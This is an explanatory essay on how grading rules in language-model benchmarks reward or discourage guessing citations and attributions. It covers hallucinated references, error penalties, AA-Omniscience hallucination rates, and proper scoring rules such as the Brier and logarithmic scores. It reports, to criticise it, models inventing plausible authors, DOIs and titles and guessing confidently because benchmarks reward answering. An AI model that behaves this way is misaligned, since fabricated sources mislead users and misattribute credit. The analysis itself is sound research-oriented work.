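# How Scoring Rules and Abstention Incentives Affect Whether Language Models Name Sources They Cannot Verify

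## Citations, attributions and the option of not answering

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People often ask them for sources, such as the paper behind a claim, the author of a book or the speaker of a quotation. A model can give a name, whether or not it is right, decline to give one, or look it up if it has the tools. Which it does depends partly on how developers score its answers, both during training and in benchmarks, the standard tests that rank models.

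*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) quotes three chatbots' answers to the question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The chatbots answered in May 2025 without searching the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

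All three systems could instead have given the right title, abstained with a reply such as "I don't know", or offered a title while adding that it might be wrong. They could also have given a partial answer. ChatGPT had the university right and the year nearly right, so "a Carnegie Mellon dissertation on machine learning, from around 2001" would have been true and probably enough to find the dissertation. A model with a search tool could have looked up the title. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification, since hedging, leaving out details and asking a question back also signal uncertainty. A grader with only those three categories has to put a hedged answer in one of them, which loses information about the model's uncertainty.

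A model may still guess when the prompt allows it not to answer. The same paper describes a prompt that asked for Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. This example illustrates the problem, but with one model and one prompt it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### The fields of a reference

A birthday question is a factual question with one short answer. An attribution names the person or body that wrote, said, discovered or did something, and a wrong one gives a real person credit or blame that belongs to somebody else. A citation points to a specific work as the source of a claim. The dissertation question is a borderline case because it is phrased as a factual question, but its answer is part of a bibliographic record. Citations are harder to mark than birthdays because several papers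 may support the same claim, and a model can give the details of a real paper correctly even when that paper does not support the claim.

A full reference has at least five fields: title, authors, journal or other venue, year, and an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for a published article. A model can get some of these right and others wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and prompted the models, without web search, to supply it in full. In 7,581 replies, the title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. The journal was right in 97.1% of these replies and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those that named individual authors.

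When models got the authors wrong, they typically named the first author correctly and invented the coauthors. This is odd, because the marking allowed "et al.", so a model that gave the first author and stopped would have passed. However, the prompt asked for a complete reference, and the models mostly gave one. Being good at finding real papers also didn't make a model good at naming their authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of replies), but Opus had the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

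Wrong identifiers are hard to spot by eye. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with an identifier belonging to an orthodontics paper. When the title was real but no identifier led to it, the journal was right only 67.7% of the time and the year 65.0%. A citation can therefore have some fields right and others wrong, but a bad identifier is a sign that the other details are less reliable.

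It is less settled which field models get wrong most often. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of references that models produced from memory on 50 computer science topics, found that author lists were the least accurate field for every model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that DOIs are the least accurate field and titles the most accurate. The data from Topaz and colleagues can't resolve this disagreement, because their figure for authors covers only references whose identifier worked. The ranking also depends on the marking rule, since an author list can contain many names and a strict rule marks the whole list wrong if one name is wrong.

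### Recalled and verified sources

A model's citation of a recalled source can look identical to its citation of a verified one. A recalled source comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A verified source is one whose record or text has appeared in the model's input during the current task, such as a database entry or a document that the user supplied.

When a historian cites a book for a fact, readers assume the historian found the fact there. They can't assume this of a citation that an ordinary language model recalls from memory, because the model keeps no record of where it learned the fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, tested two families of methods for identifying the training examples that taught a model a given fact. Both were less precise than a standard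 text search with no access to the model. *NanoKnow* (2026) still describes the problem as open. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) explored training a model to output an identifier for the document its knowledge came from. Without a method like this, a model that states a fact from memory has to recall the source separately, and it may fail to do so even when the fact is correct.

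Verification can also be partial. A database record shows that a paper exists and who wrote it, but checking whether the paper supports the claim requires reading the text. Topaz and colleagues left that check to future expert review. Giving a model access to a database doesn't ensure that its citations are correct. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model may still corrupt the bibliographic data while processing its search results, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports false citations from models that had web access.

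### Why false references look right

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Some patterns recur constantly, such as spelling and the format of a reference, with its surnames and initials, plausible journal and page range. Some facts, however, follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares them to the birthdays of pets. A program can learn from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

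A model that has learned the format of references but lost the details of a particular one will make up details to fit. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis and got a nonexistent 2010 article with volume and page numbers. Some of the author names match one real study, the opening of the title matches another, and the journal is real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) inspected fabricated and unresolved citations by hand and found the same patterns: real venues with titles they never published, new combinations of surnames from the right research field, missing or invalid identifiers, and titles that nearly paraphrase a real paper. Each part of the citation looks correct on its own, so checking the format catches none of these errors.

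A pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, must be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early version of this theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover prompts and abstentions.

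The argument rests on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing only once in a random sample approximates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. So if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are of people whose birthday appears there only once, then about a fifth of new birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will concern people whose birthday never appeared there. The model has no information about those birthdays, so if it still produces dates as often as the training text does, it will be wrong about them 364 times in 365.

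The exact statement has some slack in it:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the error rate, N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of all answers the model rates above 1/|E| with the total probability of those same answers in the training distribution. With sr at 20%, a hundred million examples and δ at zero, the lower bound on err is about 18%. With one million examples it drops below 8%, so "at least about" holds only for large training sets.

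The bound rests on strong assumptions. The training text contains no errors, an idealisation meant to show that mistakes arise even then. Each question has a single right answer besides "I don't know", and that answer can be written in only one way. It is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. New questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Under these assumptions, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

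A model can also avoid the theorem's floor on errors if its δ is large. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ. Pretraining normally keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can increase δ, so the floor applies to pretrained models and not to finished chatbots.

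Kalai and Vempala warned in the original paper against applying the 20% example directly to references. Academics publish to attract notice, so even an uncited article tends to appear on a CV, a departmental page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical necessity for models to invent titles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They suggest that models invent titles because a neural network stores a list of publications poorly, and less reliably than a database built from the same training text.

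Niimi's results fit that explanation and refine it. GPT-4.1 supplied five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, and its references matched the true records more closely for papers with higher citation counts (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the count). Titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low counts, but coauthors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi suggests that titles and lead authors appear widely, while coauthors and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Some details of a well-known work can therefore be close to one-off facts, and the theorem describes the extreme end of a gradual decline in accuracy as facts become rarer.

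The sample is small, though, and citation counts are only a proxy for how often a record occurs in the training data. Niimi also found no link between citation count and getting the year right, and concluded that the model guesses the year from the topic. That is hard to reconcile with the 95.8% that Topaz and colleagues measured. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because Niimi's field-by-field analysis used only records that contained an error, while Topaz and colleagues used only references with a working identifier.

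### Calibration and coverage

The δ in the theorem is a narrow, technical kind of calibration. In the ordinary sense, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, so every abstention lowers it.

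Suppose a model receives 100 requests for the author of a quotation. It abstains on 60 and names somebody on 40, so its coverage is 40%. Of the 40 names, 30 are right. If the model gave each name a confidence of 75%, it was calibrated on those answers. If it gave the same names 95%, it was overconfident. Now suppose the user insists on a name every time, and 6 of the 60 extra names are right. Coverage rises to 100%, while right answers increase from 30 to 36 and wrong answers from 10 to 64. The model can remain calibrated if it gives each extra guess a confidence of 10%.

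A well-calibrated model can still name people it has little reason to name. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the extreme case of a model that is always wrong, always states 0% confidence and is therefore perfectly calibrated.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions and was right on 43% of those it answered. The older o4-mini answered 97% and was right on 21% of those. Which model scores higher depends on how much credit the grader gives for an abstention, and most benchmarks give none.

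## How grading rewards or discourages a guessed source

Suppose a benchmark question asks who wrote a certain book, and a model has one candidate name that is right with probability p. Binary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." Naming the candidate therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero, as it is even for a birthday picked at random.

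Kalai and colleagues prove more generally, in their Observation 1, that abstaining is never a model's best response to a binary grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Although it is uncertain which answers the grader will accept, it must accept at least one, so the probabilities that each plausible answer is acceptable add up to at least 1. Since the list of plausible answers is finite, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer scores better on average than abstaining. The result also covers models that can search, because a model can still give its best guess when a search finds nothing.

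Observation 1 shows that binary grading favors guessing, but not by how much. A blind guess scores an average of 0.25 points on a question with four options and 0.1 on a question with ten. Guessing a birthday scores less than 0.003 on average, and guessing the title of an obscure dissertation scores almost nothing. Binary grading therefore gives very little reward for inventing a reference from scratch compared with guessing on a multiple-choice test, which limits how much benchmarks can be blamed for fabricated references.

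### The error penalty and its threshold

A grader can make guessing risky by taking away L points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, and it beats an abstention when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

If the grader sets the penalty for a wrong answer to L = t/(1 − t), answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the chosen threshold t. The table lists the threshold for four penalties and the average score under each for a guess that is right 60% of the time.

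| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a confidence threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. This is a slip, since their formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold and a penalty of 2 for a threshold of two thirds. Anyone who copied the printed pair into a test would be asking for 75% confidence while rewarding answers given with more than 67% confidence.

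A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstentions. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, adding L to each score and dividing by 1 + L leaves a right answer at 1, raises a wrong answer to 0 and raises an abstention to L/(1 + L), which is t. Because every score is rescaled in the same way, the ranking of any two answers, or of any two models on the same questions, stays the same. With L = 3, however, a model that never answers scores 0 under the penalty and 75% under the equivalent reward, which makes the same behaviour look much more impressive.

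Kalai and colleagues point out that several large exams have used such penalties, including the American SAT in earlier years. The SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the success rate of a blind guess, so a student who could rule out even one option gained on average by guessing. A penalty this mild removes the expected gain from blind guessing but doesn't discourage poorly informed answers.

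The threshold rule comes from automatic character recognition, where a machine can reject a character it can't read and leave it to a person. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed when the machine should reject one. If the penalty is 1 for a misreading and d for a rejection, the machine should accept its best reading only when the probability that it is right is at least 1 − d. Setting d = 1 − t gives the rule above. Chow also showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection. The result assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. A language model that is right 50% of the time when its internal estimate is 80% will apply the threshold to the wrong number, so some scoring rules grade the stated probability itself.

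### What popular benchmarks reward

Few language-model benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which each combine several tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a model earns 0 whether it submits a broken bug fix or admits that it couldn't find a fix.

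The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that grading models sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, which raises the reward for guessing confidently.

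The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and none of them tests citations. Abstaining hardly makes sense for some tasks, such as IFEval's request for a summary of more than 300 words without any commas. There are also exceptions outside the headline rankings. HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information, and Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Still, Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks because developers quote them, and in mid-2025 the headline scores gave models almost no credit for abstaining when unsure.

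Grading had changed only slightly by late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis computes an index from nine evaluations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them, AA-Omniscience, explicitly credits a model for not answering, through a component that carries 5% of the index's total weight. Another, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, asks each model for a confidence score, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

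### Two models on SimpleQA

Which model ranks higher can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. In their companion piece, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, using 2025 figures that differ slightly from the later ones quoted above. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Under binary grading, o4-mini scores two points higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

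If each wrong answer loses L points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The scores are equal when 49L = 2, so gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks higher for any L above about 0.04. A penalty of that size discourages only guesses with less than about a 4% chance of being right, so even a very small penalty is enough to reverse the ranking. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got 2 more right. If both models had stored the same facts, those extra answers would have been right about 4% of the time. They are different models, so this illustrates the tradeoff but doesn't measure how well o4-mini guesses.

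At L = 1, which represents a user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good, the newer, more cautious model scores −4 and the older one −51. Both would have done better on these questions by always abstaining, which scores 0. The older model falls below 0 once L passes 0.32, and the newer one once L passes 0.85. These scores take the models' behaviour as fixed, but a model that knew the penalty might have abstained more often.

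### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that uses L = 1 as its main score. An automated agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models answer without tools, after an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark has two measures besides plain accuracy:

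$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions} - \text{correct}}$$

The index is the net score as a percentage. Partially correct answers and abstentions both count as 0. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

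The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it does not measure how likely an answer is to be false. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, against 39% and 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions (26% of the remaining 84%), and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, 42% of Haiku's definite answers were right and 44% of GPT-5's were. So a name from either model was about equally likely to be right, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times as high.

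A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. Another that gets five right, five wrong and abstains on 90 has a rate of about 5%, even though half its answers are false. On a 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate helps show whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer, but it has to be read alongside accuracy.

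Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. The new version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy or were already public, so its scores can't be compared directly with older ones. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the company reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

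The leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Carbon a net score of 54 and Opus 5.5 a net score of 48. Combined with the rates above, these scores imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%, while Opus was right on about 65% and wrong on 17%. Which of these two models, both among the strongest of late 2026, scores higher therefore depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Opus scores higher if L is below about a half, and Carbon scores higher if L is above that.

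The denominator also means that the company's overall index can discourage guessing more than its weights suggest. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. These two components contribute 10 × 0.50 + 5 × (1 − 0.50), or 7.5 points, to its index. Turning one abstention into a right answer adds about 0.05 points, and turning it into a wrong answer subtracts 0.10. Because a wrong answer loses about twice as much as a right answer gains, this model should answer only when it is more than two thirds sure. A wrong answer counts heavily because the hallucination rate is calculated over only the 50 questions the model did not get right. A right answer adds less than its weight suggests because it removes an abstention from the denominator, which raises the hallucination rate. The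 threshold changes with the mix of answers, so a developer cannot easily work out the incentive from the weights.

AA-Omniscience provides little direct evidence about citations. Jackson and colleagues excluded questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where a specific section matters. The benchmark does include attribution questions, though, and the grading model's instructions use one as an example. The question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, and the expected answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply disclaims knowledge but adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Ginet. The grader is told to mark this as not attempted, which earns 0, the same as a bare refusal, even though the two names could be useful to a reader.

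### Whether benchmarks cause guessing

Binary grading rewards guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but whether it explains why chatbots guess is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues write in their companion piece that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In their account, pretraining produces a model that makes plausible errors, and later training could teach it to abstain. However, developers compare versions of a model on scoreboards that count only right answers, and a version that guesses will usually score higher than one that doesn't. Benchmarks therefore help explain why models keep guessing after pretraining, where the habit begins.

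Neither Observation 1 nor the ten-benchmark survey measures how developers respond to the incentive, which also varies in size. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions, yet its accuracy was only two points below its predecessor's, a loss a developer could easily accept. On a four-option test, a model that left 40% of the questions blank would score about ten points lower than if it had guessed blindly, which could drop it many places in a ranking. If benchmarks lead models to invent references, they probably do so by training a general habit of answering, since they give so little credit for a guessed title.

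The spread between models is evidence against a simple version of the claim. Developers face largely the same public benchmarks, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1 range from 4% to 59% among leading models alone. Rates can also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Binary benchmarks evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing a model that guesses less. However, AA-Omniscience was by then part of a prominent index, so the fall could also be evidence that better scoring reduces guessing. The figures are consistent with both explanations because nobody held the rest of the training fixed.

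Higher scores on the original 6,000 questions don't necessarily show that models have become more restrained, either. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 at launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mostly through higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the later copy of the leaderboard, the top score was 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, with an accuracy of 67%. That implies wrong answers on about 24% of the questions, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% right. Between these two Anthropic models, 31 points of the improvement came from more right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones, while the hallucination rate rose from about 49% to about 73%. Because greater knowledge raises a penalised score as well as a binary one, a developer can climb this leaderboard without teaching a model to hold back when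 it doesn't know the answer.

A rival explanation is that human raters, rather than benchmarks, encourage models to guess sources. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to favour the preferred ones. A rater without time to look up a reference may well prefer a complete, confident citation to an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is at best a partial reply to the explanation, because raters can recognise a popular misconception far more easily than an invented coauthor.

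Raters nevertheless create the same kind of incentive to guess as binary grading. If nobody checks the reference, the model's reward depends on whether the reference looks right, which is at least as likely as its being right, and an unnoticed error carries no penalty. On this view, Kalai and colleagues have identified the right mechanism but only one of the places where it operates. Changing the leaderboards would then leave part of the problem unsolved unless developers also paid raters to look up sources.

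The pressure to guess may come from users instead. They notice an "I don't know" at once and may switch to a competitor's chatbot, but they may never discover that a reference is false. OpenAI nevertheless released a model that abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions when the older one had abstained on 1%, which suggests that this pressure isn't decisive. In its published guidelines for model behaviour, the company also ranks expressing uncertainty above making a confident error. But SimpleQA is a difficult test, and ordinary users would see far fewer abstentions. A company might tolerate them on obscure trivia and still resist them on the requests that bring in customers.

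All three explanations predict that models will guess, so guessing can't distinguish between them. A better test would change the scoring while keeping the training data, raters and users the same. Experiments that train one model under different rewards come closest, although they test the effect of the reward during training, not the influence of a public ranking. There is a strong case that popular benchmarks fail to reward abstention, but a much weaker one that they are the main reason models guess. The proposed reform takes little effort, so it may be worth making even if benchmarks are only a minor reason.

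### Whether penalties reward too much silence

One objection to error penalties is that they make refusing to answer look good. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have placed fourth on their benchmark, ahead of 33 systems that people were using. They reply that no model did this, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. They also suggest halving the penalty, so that a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of 0.

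A penalty for wrong answers still gives a model reason to answer when it is likely enough to be right. At L = 1, abstaining on a question that the model would get right 80% of the time forgoes 0.6 points on average. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right never averages below 0, and it outscores a model that always abstains if even one question clears the threshold. A negative score therefore means that the model answered too many questions below the threshold. If L reflects how much wrong answers actually harm the user, a model that always abstains should rank above one with a negative score.

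The reply depends on both of those conditions. Suppose a model is right on 85% of its answers but cannot tell which ones. With a wrong-answer penalty of L = 9, it averages −0.5 per question and should never answer, although a librarian who checks every reference anyway would find it very useful. For that librarian, the penalty is too high. The rest of the objection is a disagreement about L, which can't be settled without asking who is harmed by a wrong name. Publishing accuracy and the error rate separately partly avoids this difficulty, since readers can then apply their own penalty.

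### What these scores leave out for a full reference

All of this assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, which suits a birthday better than a full reference. Kalai and colleagues apply their framework to longer answers by counting a response with any falsehood as an error, though they note that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Under this rule, each extra field can only lower the chance of a right answer. If a model is 90% sure of each of five fields and the errors are independent, it gets the whole reference right only 59% of the time. It would have to be about 94% sure of each field to clear the 75% threshold for L = 3.

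The alternative is to grade each field separately. The following table uses invented probabilities for a paper that a model half remembers.

| Field | Chance of being right | Average points at L = 0 | Average points at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First author | 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Coauthors | 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Year | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| DOI | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

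With no penalty, the model scores highest by filling in every field, including a DOI that is probably false. With L = 1, it scores highest by giving the title, first author and year and leaving the rest blank, as a careful person would. The same penalty leads to a worse result under the strict rule. The DOI is right at most 30% of the time, so the whole reference can't be right more often than that, and the model loses at least 0.4 points on average by answering. It would score better by not answering, and the user would lose a title that was 90% likely to be correct.

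Grading each field separately also has a flaw, because a model can often guess the journal and year from the topic. Suppose it invents a title and a DOI but gets the first author, journal and year of the intended paper right. At L = 1 it earns three points and loses two, so it scores higher than if it had abstained, even though the paper it cites doesn't exist. A grader can prevent this by first checking that the title and identifier lead to the same real work and counting the other fields only if they do. Even then, a single penalty treats a wrong page number the same as a wrong author, although only the wrong author gives someone else credit for the work.

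A grader with only one stored reference will mark a different but equally good paper as wrong. This lowers p, the chance that a named source is marked correct, for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Under an error penalty, abstaining can therefore score higher than naming a source, even when the model has a usable one.

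## What proper scoring rules reward

Under an error penalty, the grader sees only a name or an abstention, not the model's estimate of how likely the name is to be correct. Under a scoring rule for stated probabilities, the model reports that estimate and the grader scores it.

Suppose a model considers three candidate authors for a quotation and gives A a probability of 0.55, B 0.30 and C 0.15. Under binary grading it should name A, which scores 0.55 points on average. With an error penalty of L = 1, naming A scores 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10 on average, so it should still name A. With L = 3 the average is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so it should abstain. A model that was 70% sure of A should reply in the same way under all three rules, so a grader can't distinguish the two models by their replies.

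Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the property that such a rule needs. Write S(q, i) for the score a model gets if it states the probabilities q and author i turns out to be the right one, with higher scores better. If the model's real beliefs are p, it expects to score

$$S(q,p) = \sum_i p_i\, S(q,i).$$

The rule is proper if S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for all p and q, so no other report scores higher than the honest one. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p, so every other report scores lower.

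Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If a model's score is the probability it gave to the true author, an honest report scores 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415 on average, while claiming certainty in A scores 0.55, so the model does best by exaggerating. Binary grading is proper but not strictly proper if it gives 1 point whenever the author with the highest stated probability is the right one. The honest report and the claim of certainty then both score 0.55 on average, so the model has no incentive either to misstate its confidence or to report it truthfully.

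### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a scoring scheme that couldn't influence forecasts in any undesirable way, because a forecaster who knows the scheme may predict whatever scores well. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he took the stated probability of each possible outcome, subtracted 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, squared the difference, and added up the squares. The result is a loss, so lower is better. It ranges from 0 for a correct forecast made with certainty to 2 for a wrong one made with certainty.

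| Stated probabilities for A, B, C | Loss if A is right | Loss if B is right | Loss if C is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 (honest) | 0.315 | 0.815 | 1.115 | 0.585 |
| 1, 0, 0 (certain of A) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.900 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (no idea) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Overclaiming and feigned ignorance both raise the model's expected penalty by the squared distance between its stated probabilities and its real beliefs. For certainty in A, the increase is 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.315, which is the gap between 0.900 and 0.585. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

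A chatbot usually gives one name, so it is simpler to score one number: the stated confidence q that the name is right. Let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the loss be (q − y)². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 &= q^2 - 2pq + p \\
&= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the first term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p, so the binary Brier score is strictly proper. The second term is the loss that remains even for an honest model. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

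The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. With natural logarithms, the honest report on the quotation scores −0.975 on average. Putting 99% on A and 0.5% on each of the others scores −2.39 on average. Complete certainty in A has an average score of minus infinity, because there is a 45% chance that the true author is someone given a probability of zero. The Brier score limits the penalty for such an error to 2.

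The logarithmic and Brier scores also treat the wrong candidates differently. If A is right, a model that gave A 0.55 gets the same logarithmic score however it divided the other 0.45. Its Brier loss is 0.315 if it split the remainder into 0.30 and 0.15, but 0.405 if it put all of it on B. Whether that difference should count is a matter of taste, but for a quotation it seems odd to penalize a model for giving the remainder to one strong rival instead of two weaker ones.

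There are infinitely many other strictly proper scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces their general description from John McCarthy in 1956, through later extensions, to Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 journal article. Leonard Savage's 1971 version is the easiest to picture. Plot the expected score of an honest model against its belief p. Any fixed report q gives a straight line on the same plot, because its expected score is a weighted average of two fixed numbers. The line meets the curve at p = q, where the report is honest. If the curve bends upwards and the line is a tangent to it, the line lies below the curve everywhere else, so every dishonest report scores less than the honest one. Savage's result is that all proper scores arise in this way. A designer can therefore start from any upward-bending curve G(p) and read off the score:

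$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

### Averaging over thresholds

Error penalties and proper scores look like rival ways to mark a model, but the second can be built from the first. Go back to the version of the threshold rule with partial credit, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. The model gives its best answer and a confidence q. The grader counts the answer if q is above t and otherwise treats the reply as an abstention. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the model's score is

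$$\int_0^q y\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qy + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac12 + \frac12\left[\,y - (q-y)^2\,\right].$$

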